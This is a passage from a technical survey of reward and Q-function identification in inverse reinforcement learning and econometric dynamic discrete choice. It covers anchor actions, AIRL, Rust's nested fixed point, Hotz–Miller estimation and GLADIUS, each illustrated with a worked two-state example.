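The second step writes that value in two ways. The softmax rule gives Q*(s,a_s) = V*(s) + ln π*(a_s|s). The soft Bellman equation, with a reward of 0, gives Q*(s,a_s) = β E[V*(s')], where s' is the state that follows the anchor. Setting the two equal gives

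V*(s) = −ln π*(a_s|s) + β E[V*(s') | s, a_s].

This is one linear equation per state, and it contains no unknown reward. It has only one bounded solution, for the same reason the soft Bellman equation does.

The third step works backwards from V*. The softmax rule gives the anchor's Q value, the log ratios give the other Q values, and the rearranged soft Bellman equation gives the rewards.

In the two-state example, suppose the analyst knows that switching pays 0 in both states. The expert switches with probability 1/2 in L and 1/16 in R, so the two equations are

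- V(L) = V(R)/2 + ln 2
- V(R) = V(L)/2 + ln 16.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(L) = V(L)/4 + ln 8, so V(L) = ln 16 and V(R) = ln 64. The Q values for switching are ln 16 − ln 2 = ln 8 in L and ln 64 − ln 16 = ln 4 in R. Staying has the same Q value as switching in L, ln 8, and a Q value ln 15 higher than switching in R, ln 60. The rewards for staying are then ln 8 − ln 4 = ln 2 in L and ln 60 − ln 8 = ln 7.5 in R. All four Q values and all four rewards are correct.

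This works because an expert that avoids an action with no immediate reward must have something better to do, and we can measure how much better by how strongly it avoids the action. Repeatedly substituting the equation for V* into itself gives V*(s) as the discounted sum of −ln π*(a_s|s) along the path that always takes the anchor.

The anchor's reward can be any known value, not only 0, and is added to the right side of the equation. If staying is the anchor, with its true rewards of ln 2 and ln 7.5, the equations again give ln 16 and ln 64.

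Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour. For any policy and any assumed anchor rewards, the three steps produce a Q function that fits, so the data can never contradict a false anchor. If the analyst had assumed that the reward for staying was 0, the same steps would have given V(L) = 1.39 and V(R) = 0.13, also with a perfect fit. The theorem recovers Q* only when the anchor rewards are the expert's own. Setting them to zero for convenience just selects one member of the shaping family.

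The theorem also fails if some states have no anchor. Suppose the analyst knows only that switching out of L has reward 0. The equation for L remains, but nothing determines V(R). Taking V(R) = ln 16, for example, gives V(L) = ln 8 and a reward of −1.04 for switching out of R. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour and is consistent with everything the analyst knows.

As Magnac and Thesmar originally stated the result, the analyst must supply the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, as well as current and future preferences for the reference action. For each choice of these, exactly one set of utilities fits the data. They also show that an anchor is still needed under two assumptions economists often make, that one choice ends the decision problem for good or that the values at some final date are known. Because their model lets preferences change over time,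 it needs a known reference action in every period.

Even without an anchor, the data determine how much better it is to take some action now and the reference action next than to take the reference action twice, with optimal behaviour afterwards in both cases. Starting from L with switching as the reference, staying and then switching is better than switching twice by (1/2) ln 8, or 1.04. The figure is the same for the second expert constructed earlier, which behaves identically but has different rewards. Magnac and Thesmar also use this quantity to identify the discount factor. If the analyst knows that it is equal in two states, subtracting one state's equation from the other's gives a linear equation in β, which has one solution unless the coefficient on β is zero.

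### AIRL and the log-probability it learns

Machine-learning researchers have usually preferred to restrict the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed AIRL, which modifies GAIL's discriminator so that a reward can be read from it. The simplest version has the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [ exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ],

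where π is the learner's current policy and f is a function to be learned. The log-odds are f(s,a) − ln π(a|s), and AIRL uses them as the learner's reward. Averaging −ln π(a|s) over the learner's actions gives its entropy, so the learner is in effect doing entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. This requires exp f(s,a) = π*(a|s), and therefore

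f(s,a) = ln π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

In the example, f is −0.69 for both actions in L, −0.06 for staying in R and −2.77 for switching out of it. Kang points out that f contains only the expert's log choice probabilities. Used as rewards, these values belong to the shaping family, with every state's value set to zero, but they are not the true rewards.

Fu and colleagues recognised the problem and gave f more structure. In the full version of AIRL,

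f(s,a,s') = g(s) + β h(s') − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward and h a shaping term that absorbs the value function. g must depend only on the state. If it could also depend on the action, any h would work, because g could be set to ln π*(a|s) − β h(s') + h(s).

### When a state-only reward can be separated from value

Suppose the true reward is r(s) and each action leads to one definite next state s'. Then ln π*(a|s) = r(s) + β V*(s') − V*(s), so g = r and h = V* is one solution. To see whether there are others, write δ = g − r and Δ = h − V* for the errors. Subtracting the two expressions gives

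δ(s) − Δ(s) + β Δ(s') = 0 for every state and action.

The first two terms do not depend on the action, so Δ must be the same at every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state. If chains of these links connect all states, and every state can follow some state, possibly itself, then Δ equals one constant c everywhere. The equation then gives δ = (1 − β)c. AIRL therefore recovers g = r + (1 − β)c and h = V* + c, so the Q function g(s) + β h(s') equals Q* + c.

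Kang lists four conditions for this result: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a transition graph that is connected and covers all states, and an exactly attained optimum. The two-state example satisfies the second and third, since both L and R can follow L. It violates the first, because staying in L gives a reward of ln 2 and switching gives 0.

With a state-only reward, two actions in the same state would differ only in where they lead. Since L and R can each be reached from both states, the expert would move to R with the same probability from either. But it moves to R with probability 1/2 from L and 15/16 from R. No g and h reproduce these probabilities, so the discriminator cannot reach its optimum, and the last condition fails too.

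Cao and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. A state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

ln π*(a|s) − ln π*(b|s) = β ( E[v(s') | s, a] − E[v(s') | s, b] )

for every state and every pair of actions. In the example, the equation for L requires v(L) = v(R), while the equation for R requires v(R) to be higher by 2 ln 15, or 5.42. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest that the analyst could use the least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. Here it would put the value of R above that of L by 2.71, about twice the true gap of 1.39.

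Passing the test does not prove that the reward is state-only. Consider another expert in the same environment that receives ln 9 in R and 0 in L, whatever it does. It moves to R three-quarters of the time from either state, and it values R more than L by ln 9. An expert that instead receives ln 3 for each move that ends in R, and 0 for any other move, behaves the same way but values both states equally. Q* therefore depends on whether the expert earns its reward for being in a state or for arriving there, but a state-only analysis would give the first expert's reward in both cases.

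The graph condition fails in any system that alternates strictly between two groups of states, such as day shifts and night shifts. No state can be followed by both a day state and a night state, so nothing links the two groups. The analyst could add any constant to all the daytime rewards without changing the predicted behaviour.

Random transitions cause two problems. The first is specific to AIRL. ln π*(a|s) does not depend on which next state occurs, whereas h(s') generally does, so the discriminator may be unable to match ln π*(a|s). Kang notes that a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces h(s') with its expected value under an estimated transition model. The second problem is that, even with this change, the argument above shows only that the *expected* value of Δ is the same for every action when transitions are random.

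Linking all the states may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose there are three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the same two actions are available in each. One action always leads to state 1, and the other leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The next state's number averages 1 under both actions, so the rewards r(s) and r(s) + s produce the same behaviour, even though all three states are linked. This is a counterexample to a theorem by Fu and colleagues that assumes the graph condition but not deterministic transitions. The proof requires all possible next states to have the same potential, but only the expected potential has to be the same for each action. Their more specific claim that AIRL recovers the true reward is limited to deterministic environments.

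Cao and colleagues had already warned that the graph condition is not sufficient under some interpretations, and they give the exact requirement. A state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next state doesn't depend on the action, whatever the current state. This holds if the links connect all states and each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. The three-state example fails the second part of this condition because it has only two actions for three next states.

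### What AIRL recovered in experiments

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on small environments with 16 states, four actions and random transition matrices. The true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state, apart from a constant that the comparison removed. It returned a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action. When the transition matrix changed, the policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy trained on the shaped reward was only slightly better than random choice.

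The success is consistent with Cao and colleagues' condition even if the transitions were random. Comparing four actions gives three equations in each state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values, which would normally determine those values up to a constant.

The larger experiments measured performance, not the reward itself. In a maze whose walls moved after training, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. On the "ant" task described earlier, it scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for GAIL and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. So the learned reward was useful after the change, but these results don't show that it was correct up to a constant.

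The restriction can also make imitation worse. On the unmodified Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. This may be because the task's reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

### The same reward under two conditions

Changing the discount or the transition law changes the value of what follows an action but not the action's immediate reward. A second policy for the same reward, under a different discount or transition law, can therefore help separate the two.

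Let π and π̃ be the policies of two experts with the same reward, and let v and ṽ be their unknown value functions. Each policy gives its own expression for the reward, and the two must agree:

ln π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s')] = ln π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − β̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s')],

where β̃ and Ẽ refer to the second expert's discount and transition law. With n states and m actions, this is a system of nm linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if, whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

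w(s) − β E[w(s')] = w̃(s) − β̃ Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action,

at least one of them is constant. Their theorem says that in this case the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or else no common reward exists.

The calculation is short in the two-state example if the second expert has a discount of zero. It then chooses in proportion to the exponential of the immediate reward, so it stays with probability 2/3 in L and 15/17 in R. The odds of staying are 2 and 7.5, whereas the first expert's are 1 and 15. The first expert's log-odds differ from the second's only because it also cares about the value of the next state, which carries a weight of 1/2:

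- in L, ln 1 − ln 2 = [v(L) − v(R)]/2
- in R, ln 15 − ln 7.5 = [v(R) − v(L)]/2.

Both equations give v(R) − v(L) = ln 4, the true gap. All rewards are then determined up to a common constant. The agreement between the two equations is also a check on the assumption that the experts share a reward.

The overall level of the rewards remains unknown, because adding the same number to every reward changes neither expert's policy. Cao and colleagues note that determining it requires observing a reward or a value in at least one state.

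Two different environments are not always different enough. Suppose the second expert has a discount of 3/4 instead of zero, but each intended move goes wrong with probability 1/6 and leads to the other state. For an action intended to lead to s', the discounted value of the next state is

(3/4) [ (5/6) ṽ(s') + (1/6) ṽ(other) ] = (1/2) ṽ(s') + (1/8) [ ṽ(L) + ṽ(R) ].

The last term is the same for every action in every state, so it does not affect behaviour. The extra patience and extra noise cancel, and the second expert's policy is identical to the first's for every possible reward. If the day-and-night system keeps alternating, changing the discount alone also cannot determine the difference in level between the two groups.

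Near-failures matter too, because an analyst has to estimate the policies. Cao and colleagues measure sensitivity to estimation errors by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The constant always makes the smallest zero.) In the example, this ratio is about 4 when the second expert's discount is 0 and about 49 when it is 0.45, close to the first expert's 0.5.

Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test with ten states, five actions and discounts of 0.95 and 0.25. Fitting one policy from six random starting points reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but gave the wrong rewards. Fitting both policies recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The test used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it supports the theorem but doesn't show how much data the method would need.

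A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. As the deadline approaches, fewer future rewards remain, so the expert's policy changes even though its reward function does not. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in every period and the terminal reward is known. In the two-state example, it is enough to observe many experts that start in L and make two decisions. Magnac and Thesmar's negative result on final dates does not contradict this, because their model lets preferences vary over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows rewards to vary by period and finds a separate shaping function for each period, even though the terminal shaping function is zero.

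### What each assumption asks of the analyst

All of these results assume that the expert's policy, discount and transition law are known. They differ in what else the analyst must know and in whether the data can show that this extra assumption is false.

| | Anchor actions | State-only reward | Two discounts or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional knowledge | The reward of one action in every state | No reward depends on the action | Both experts have the same reward |
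| Still unknown | Nothing | One constant | One constant |
| Can the data contradict it? | No | Yes | Yes, if the equations have no common solution |
| Strict alternation between two groups of states | Q* is still identified | Not identified | Not identified if both environments alternate |

An anchor, meaning an action whose reward is already known, requires the most factual knowledge but also narrows down the Q function the most. It works well for decisions such as replacing an engine, where the analyst can look up the price of one option. It is harder to justify for a robot demonstration, where no action has an obvious reward. A second environment is useful when a natural change provides one, but people's preferences may change along with their circumstances. With either approach, a single known reward is enough to remove the remaining constant.

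### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) extends the question to two players with opposite interests and entropy-regularised strategies. It describes the Q function at each step with d parameters and derives equations for them from both players' equilibrium strategies. The Q function is unique if and only if the combined equations have rank d at every step. Adding the same number to all payoffs in a state does not change the equilibrium, so the rank condition can hold only if the parametrisation supplies extra information by excluding such shifts.

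When a rank condition of this kind fails, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour, in particular how a follower responds to a leader. Such a reward may be enough to predict responses, but it need not be the true reward.

Other work uses prior beliefs about what rewards look like. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that can change over time and assumes that they are sparse or have low rank. In the two-state example, a preference for rewards with many zeros would not single out the true reward. Six rewards, including the true one, explain the behaviour with two zeros each, and no reward that explains it has more.

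*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds no such assumption and treats the reward as only partially identified by one environment. It selects one compatible reward by least squares and proves how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. The guarantee applies to the selected reward, which need not be the expert's.

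## How do estimators with a transition model recover it?

If the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state (the anchor action), the expert's policy and the transition law determine Q*. With finite data, the analyst has to estimate both and then solve a Bellman equation. Economists have done this since the 1980s, usually with a reward formula that has only a few unknown parameters. Such a formula can replace the anchor actions only if it is correct.

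### What a reward formula adds to the likelihood

Behavioural cloning maximises the likelihood of the expert's choices over all Q functions, which leaves one number per state open.

Suppose instead that Q must solve the soft Bellman equation for a reward r_θ(s,a), where θ is a short list of parameters. Shifting Q in one state changes the corresponding reward, which may then not equal r_θ for any θ. By the shaping theorem, two values of θ give the same policy only if their rewards differ by shaping. If no two of these rewards differ by shaping, at most one of their Q functions reproduces π*. If the true reward is also among them, that function is Q*.

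In the two-state example, suppose the analyst assumes a reward of 0 for switching, θ_L for staying in L, and θ_R for staying in R. A shaping term that keeps both switching rewards at 0 must satisfy Φ(L) = Φ(R)/2 and Φ(R) = Φ(L)/2, so Φ is zero in both states. The likelihood then has its maximum at the true rewards, ln 2 and ln 7.5.

Rawat and Rust state the requirement as having fewer parameters than the policy has free probabilities, but this is not sufficient. In the example, the policy has two free probabilities. A formula that gives every action the same unknown reward has only one parameter, yet every value of that parameter produces the same policy.

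A wrong formula can also fit perfectly. Suppose the analyst assumes one bonus for staying, the same in both states, and another for taking any action in state R.

| State | Action | True reward | Reward under the two-bonus formula | Q* | Q under the two-bonus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.69 | 1.35 | 2.08 | 3.40 |
| L | switch | 0 | 0 | 2.08 | 3.40 |
| R | stay | 2.01 | 3.34 | 4.09 | 6.74 |
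| R | switch | 0 | 1.98 | 1.39 | 4.03 |

Under the two-bonus formula, there is also only one Q function that reproduces the expert's choices, but in that function R is worth 2.71 more than L, while the true difference is 1.39. Both formulas give the same likelihood, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds.

A more restrictive formula can at least produce a detectable misfit. If the formula contains only a bonus for staying, the model predicts that the expert stays equally often in both states. Its best fit is a probability of 0.64 in each, although the expert stays with probability 0.50 in L and 0.94 in R. More data would make this misfit clearer but would not remove it.

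### Rust's nested fixed point

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the engine-replacement decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In its nested fixed point algorithm, an outer loop searches for the θ that maximises the likelihood. For each θ, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for Q_θ, and the softmax of Q_θ gives the choice probabilities. The full likelihood multiplies these by the probabilities of the recorded transitions, so the analyst can estimate the transition law either before the reward or together with it.

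Suppose the outer loop in the example starts with θ_L and θ_R at zero. The inner solution is then 0.69 for every state and action, and the model's expert chooses each action with equal probability. If the likelihood weights later choices by the discount, its slope in each parameter is the expert's occupancy for staying in that state minus the model's. This is 0.34 − 0.375 = −0.035 for L and 0.30 − 0.125 = 0.175 for R. The first step therefore lowers the reward for staying in L, although the true reward is positive. As θ_R rises, the inner solution makes moving to R more attractive, so the reward for staying in L must rise to explain why the expert is indifferent there. The search ends at θ_L = ln 2 and θ_R = ln 7.5.

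At that point the model's occupancies for staying equal the expert's. Rawat and Rust note that maximum likelihood with a linear reward always matches the expert's discounted feature totals. This kind of occupancy matching recovers Q* because only one reward allowed by the formula produces the match.

With unlimited data, the likelihood is highest when the divergence between π* and the model's policy is zero. If the formula and the transition model are both correct, and the formula identifies the reward, this happens only at Q*. Kang and colleagues list an error rate of N^(−1/2) for the nested fixed point, where N is the sample size. According to Rawat and Rust, the method has the usual efficiency of maximum likelihood.

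Its weakness is that the inner loop takes a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one round of simple iteration is proportional to |A||S|², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Kang's lower figure, |S||A|, can hold only if each action leads to a limited number of next states. With β = 0.99, shrinking the error a thousandfold takes up to 687 rounds. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but each can take on the order of |S|³ operations. A problem with ten state variables at 20 levels each has about ten trillion states, so even storing the values is difficult.

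Su and Judd proposed removing the inner loop by maximizing the likelihood over Q as well as the other unknowns, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. They reported large speed gains, but Rawat and Rust attribute these to a comparison with an inner loop that used slow iterations. When the inner loop uses Newton's method, the two approaches take roughly the same time. A 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids the inner loop by using a dual form of the Bellman equation, and reportedly makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

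Another option is to approximate Q with a flexible function and subtract a multiple of its mean squared Bellman residual from the log-likelihood. Luo and Sang's version is consistent only if the approximating function becomes more flexible at a suitable rate as the sample grows. The residual is useful because it is computed with r_θ, a reward that the formula restricts. If the reward were instead computed freely from Q, every residual would be zero, as the discussion of IQ-Learn showed.

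### Hotz and Miller's choice probabilities

Hotz and Miller's 1993 method avoids solving for Q at every trial value of θ. It first estimates the expert's choice probabilities and the transition law directly from the record, then solves linear equations for the values. If each state has an anchor, the equation for V* from the anchor-action theorem is enough to find them.

When the reward formula is linear in θ, the analyst instead multiplies each parameter by the expected discounted number of times its reward will be collected, then adds these products and the expected future entropy bonus to get Q. None of these expectations depends on θ once the policy is known, so the analyst computes them once. Here are the expectations for the formula with rewards θ_L and θ_R for staying.

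| State | Action | Expected stays in L | Expected stays in R | Future entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 1.34 | 0.30 | 0.546 |
| L | switch | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.252 |
| R | stay | 0.02 | 1.90 | 0.252 |
| R | switch | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.546 |

For example, Q(L, stay) is 1.34 θ_L + 0.30 θ_R + 0.546. The difference between staying and switching must equal the log ratio of the expert's choice probabilities, which is 0 in L and ln 15 in R:

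- 1.32 θ_L − 0.60 θ_R + 0.294 = 0
- −0.32 θ_L + 1.60 θ_R − 0.294 = 2.708.

The solution is θ_L = 0.693 and θ_R = 2.015, which are the true rewards, and substituting them into the table gives Q*. When the policy has more free probabilities than the formula has parameters, usually no θ fits all the estimated log ratios exactly. The analyst then picks the θ that maximises the likelihood, as in an ordinary logit regression.

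The estimates converge to Q* under the same conditions as Rust's, and Kang and colleagues list the same N^(−1/2) rate. But noise in the estimated choice probabilities enters the linear equations, which makes the method less efficient. To address this, Aguirregabiria and Mira compute new choice probabilities from the fitted model and repeat the estimation. Rawat and Rust report that if this procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as a nested fixed point search on the likelihood of the choices. In the example, repeating doesn't improve the estimate, because two parameters can fit two estimated probabilities exactly and both methods give the same answer.

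Rare actions make the estimates from both methods unreliable. Suppose the record contains 50 visits to R and an even split of choices in L. The true value of V*(R) is 4.16, but the estimate is 4.75 if the expert switches out of R twice in those visits and 3.83 if it switches four times. About one record in 25 would contain no switch, and the estimate would then be infinite.

### Errors in the transition model

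Both methods can fit the expert's choices perfectly even when their transition model is wrong. Suppose the analyst knows that switching has a reward of 0 but wrongly believes that a switch out of L fails a quarter of the time and leaves the expert in L. The estimated values are then 2.52 for L and 4.03 for R, instead of 2.77 and 4.16. The estimated rewards for staying are also too low, at 0.57 in L and 1.95 in R.

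If the mistake is instead about switching out of R, the values are too high by 0.25 in R and 0.13 in L. These errors are just as large as before, even though the expert's occupancy for this switch is only 0.02, compared with 0.34 for switching out of L. The errors depend on how the action enters the value equations, and both switches serve as anchors.

With anchors, the largest error in the state values is at most β/(1 − β) times the largest error in the expected value of the state that follows an anchor. This factor is 1 in the example and 99 when β = 0.99.

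The N^(−1/2) rates assume that the transition model converges at least that fast, as it does with finitely many states or a correct formula with a few parameters. For continuous states without such a formula, Kang gives a rate of N^(−c/d), where d is the dimension of the state and c depends on how smooth the transition law is. With c = 2 and d = 10, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Hotz and Miller's method saves computation but does not avoid this slow convergence.

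Some actions end the problem or reset the state, such as replacing an engine, and Kang and colleagues point out that these can make estimation easier. Two plans that lead to the same state have the same value from then on, so that value cancels when the analyst compares the plans. The analyst still needs a transition model for the steps before the plans reach that state.

### Offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

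Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, adapted the likelihood approach to large problems in which the learner cannot try anything out. Their method uses a small set of expert trajectories and a larger set of transitions, which can come from other policies. It has three parts:

- It fits a transition model P̂ to the transitions.
- For the current reward r_θ, it looks for the policy that maximises discounted reward plus entropy in the model, with a penalty U(s,a) wherever the model is uncertain.
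- It changes θ to make the expert's actions more likely under that policy.

Kang calls this algorithm a version of Hotz and Miller's method. It estimates transitions first, but it computes the policy from the current reward rather than from estimated choice probabilities, so its structure is closer to Rust's. To save time, it improves the policy a little after each change in θ instead of solving the inner problem completely.

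The outer step relies on a simplification. In the model, the log-probability of an action is

ln π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) + β E_P̂[V_θ(s')] − V_θ(s).

The values telescope along the expert's trajectory and leave only −V_θ(s₀), plus an error term if the model is wrong. Zeng and colleagues drop the error term, which gives a surrogate for the likelihood with a gradient that is easy to estimate. The gradient is the discounted sum of reward gradients along the expert's trajectories minus the same sum along the learner's trajectories in the model.

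Three theorems describe what this achieves.

1. For a finite environment with enough transitions from every state-action pair the expert visits, the best θ for the surrogate has nearly the highest possible likelihood. The gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). This result does not require a linear reward.
2. With a nonlinear reward, the algorithm approaches a point where the surrogate's gradient is zero, up to the error in its Q estimates. Such a point need not be the best one.
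3. With a linear reward, every point of zero gradient is a global maximum of the surrogate, so the likelihood guarantee applies to it.

Kang and colleagues mark the method's global guarantee as "Linear only", which is right for the optimisation but not for the statistical result in the first theorem. With a linear reward, the surrogate is concave in θ for the same reason that IQ-Learn's unpenalised objective is concave in the reward, so Zeng and colleagues seem to be mistaken in saying that the linear case is not concave. This concavity gives a shorter proof that every point of zero gradient is a global maximum.

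Kang's lecture note says the paper bounds the squared error of the reward by a term of order N^(−1/2) plus a model error, but none of the paper's three theorems does this. They concern the likelihood and, when some θ reproduces the expert's policy exactly, the divergence between the expert's policy and the fitted one. The error in Q can be large even when this divergence is small. Suppose the expert in the example leaves R one time in 16 and the fitted policy leaves it one time in 25. The likelihood gap is only 0.004, but with the switching rewards set to 0, the estimate of Q*(R, stay) is too high by 0.62.

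The penalty can produce wrong Q values even when the learned policy matches the expert's exactly. Suppose the transition model is correct, but the method subtracts 0.5 from the reward for switching out of R because the data contain few such switches. The true switching rewards are still fixed at 0, and the method adjusts the learned rewards for staying until its policy matches the expert's. The resulting Q values are too low by 0.33 in L and 0.67 in R.

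The method therefore recovers Q* in the limit if the reward formula is correct and identifies the reward, the transition model becomes exact, the penalty disappears, and the search finds the global maximum. But one version of the penalty that Zeng and colleagues use may not disappear, because it is based on the model's predicted variance for the next state, which stays positive in an environment with random transitions however much data there is.

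The experiments measure the policy's performance. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, with 5,000 expert steps and the transition data that best covered the expert's behaviour, the method scored 11,231, compared with 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for behavioural cloning. On Hopper with transitions from a mediocre policy, it scored 2,453, below behavioural cloning's 2,801.

The reward in these experiments was a neural network that took the state and action as input. The third theorem does not cover such a network, and one flexible enough to represent shaping terms cannot identify Q*. Zeng and colleagues also used a learned reward to label a different set of transitions and trained a new policy on them, which performed similarly. They take this as evidence of a high-quality reward, but a reward with the wrong state values could have produced the same result, because both sets of transitions came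 from the same simulated environment, where shaping a reward does not change the best policy.

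## Can the true Q function be estimated without a transition model?

The true Q function can be estimated without a transition model if the analyst knows the anchor rewards and accepts some other conditions in place of the model. The anchor-action theorem uses the transition law only to compute E[V*(s')], the expected value of the state that follows the anchor. This is one number for each state, whereas a transition model describes the whole distribution of next states. Each recorded transition supplies an unbiased sample of that number, which is the value of the state that came next. The difficulty arises when the analyst squares an error that contains this sample.

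### The bias from squaring a single transition

For a candidate Q function and a pair whose reward is known, write the Bellman residual as

B(s,a) = Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − β E[V_Q(s')].

Computing B requires the transition law. A recorded transition gives a version with the observed next state in place of the expectation,

δ = Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − β V_Q(s'),

which is known as the temporal-difference error. The two differ by β times the deviation of V_Q(s') from its mean. That deviation averages zero, so δ is an unbiased estimate of B. When we square δ and average over next states, however, only the cross term disappears:

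E[δ²] = B² + β² Var(V_Q(s')).

Transitions in the two-state example are certain, so the variance there is zero. The bias appears if a switch out of L succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the expert in L. Setting the switch's known reward to (1/2) ln 2, or 0.347, instead of 0 keeps every Q* value as it was. The state after an attempted switch is worth 2.77 or 4.16, with equal probability, and δ at the true Q function is 0.347 or −0.347. These errors average zero, as they should, but their squares average 0.120, which is β² = 1/4 times the variance of 0.480.

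The extra term causes a bias because it varies with the Q function. It is smaller for functions that give L and R similar values, so minimising the squared error favours those functions. If we hold the choice probabilities at the expert's and choose the levels of Q in L and R to minimise the average of δ² over the switches, we get V(L) = 2.43 and V(R) = 3.00, although the true values are 2.77 and 4.16. (The switches have occupancies of 0.405 in L and 0.012 in R in the altered environment.) The average is 0.020 at this solution and 0.049 at Q*, so the estimate would be wrong even with an unlimited record.

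Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would solve the problem, because the product of their temporal-difference errors has expected value B². The name "double sampling" comes from this remedy. Kang says that offline data never contain two next states for one pair, which is true of continuous states but not of small environments. With n visits to a pair, the analyst can average the next-state values before squaring, which cuts the bias to β² Var/n. Fifty switches out of L would reduce it from 0.120 to 0.002. But averaging amounts to using the observed transition frequencies as a transition model, and it doesn't help when no state recurs in the data.

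### A criterion with Q* as its only minimum

Leave the sampling problem aside for a moment and suppose that B is available. Kang and colleagues propose to minimise

R(Q) = E_{d*}[ −ln π_Q(a|s) ] + E_{d*}[ 1{a = a_s} B(s,a)² ],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q, and the indicator 1{a = a_s} is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term is the loss that behavioural cloning minimises. The second contains only rewards that the analyst knows, so the criterion needs no formula for the others. Replacing the expectations with averages over the data gives what statisticians call empirical risk minimisation.

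Q* is the only minimiser on the states the expert visits. The first term reaches its lowest value exactly when π_Q equals π* in every visited state. The second term is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the anchor's Bellman equation holds in every visited state, since the softmax expert takes the anchor with positive probability everywhere. Q* achieves both minima, so any function that minimises the sum must also minimise each term. By the anchor-action theorem, only Q* satisfies both conditions. Unvisited states don't affect this result, because every state that can follow an anchor in a visited state is also visited.

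In the original example, where switching is certain and has a reward of 0, Q* scores 0.546. The second expert's Q function, which produces identical behaviour, gives the same first term. Its residuals are ln 2 for switching out of L and −ln 4 for switching out of R, so the second term adds 0.34 × 0.480 + 0.02 × 1.922 = 0.202.

Like IQ-Learn's, this criterion adds a penalty to the likelihood, but here the penalty is zero at the true Q function. Multiplying the penalty by any positive weight doesn't change the minimiser, at least with unlimited data. The criterion still relies on the anchor rewards being true.

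### Removing the bias with a second regression

The analyst can subtract the variance if it can be estimated, and a variance is the smallest mean squared error that a constant prediction can achieve:

Var(V_Q(s')) = min_ζ E[ (V_Q(s') − ζ)² ].

The best ζ is the mean of V_Q(s'). Since this mean differs between pairs, let ζ(s,a) be a function, fitted by regressing the next state's value on the current state and action. Then

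B² = E[δ²] − β² min_ζ E[ (V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a))² ].

For the uncertain switch out of L, the regression gives ζ = 3.47, halfway between the two values. The remaining squared error is 0.480, so the correction is 0.120 and the corrected loss at Q* is zero.

Kang and colleagues derive the same formula from an identity used earlier in reinforcement learning, B² = max_h (2Bh − h²). For a fixed h, 2Bh − h² is linear in B, so one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. Substituting h = Q − r − βζ gives the formula above. The full problem is then to minimise the criterion over Q while maximising it over ζ, where the maximisation makes ζ's prediction error small.

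The gradient shows how the correction works. Write V' for the observed V_Q(s') and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters of Q. With ζ held fixed, the gradient of the corrected loss for one transition is

2(Q − r − βV') ∇Q − 2β(Q − r − βζ) ∇V'.

The uncorrected loss would have V' in both brackets. In its second term, the random V' multiplies its own gradient, which creates the bias. The correction replaces this V' with the predicted mean, so the expected gradient is exactly that of B² when ζ is accurate.

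### GLADIUS step by step

The algorithm for this problem is GLADIUS (gradient-based learning with ascent-descent for inverse utility learning from samples). It uses separate functions for Q and ζ, typically neural networks, and repeats three steps.

1. Draw two batches of transitions from the record.
2. Hold Q fixed, compute V_Q(s') for the transitions in one batch, and take a gradient step that makes ζ(s,a) predict these values better. This is the "ascent" step, because the prediction error enters the criterion with a minus sign.
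3. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions plus, for the anchor transitions in the other batch, δ² − β²(V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a))².

After the last round, the estimated reward is r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a). This requires ζ for every action, so the regression in the second step uses all transitions, although the Bellman term uses only anchors. When transitions are deterministic, as in the original example, the variance is zero and the algorithm can omit ζ.

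An analyst can also predict behaviour under a different reward without a transition model, by assigning the new rewards to the recorded transitions and running an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on them. Predicting the effect of a change in the transition law still requires a model of that law.

### Why gradient descent can find the minimum

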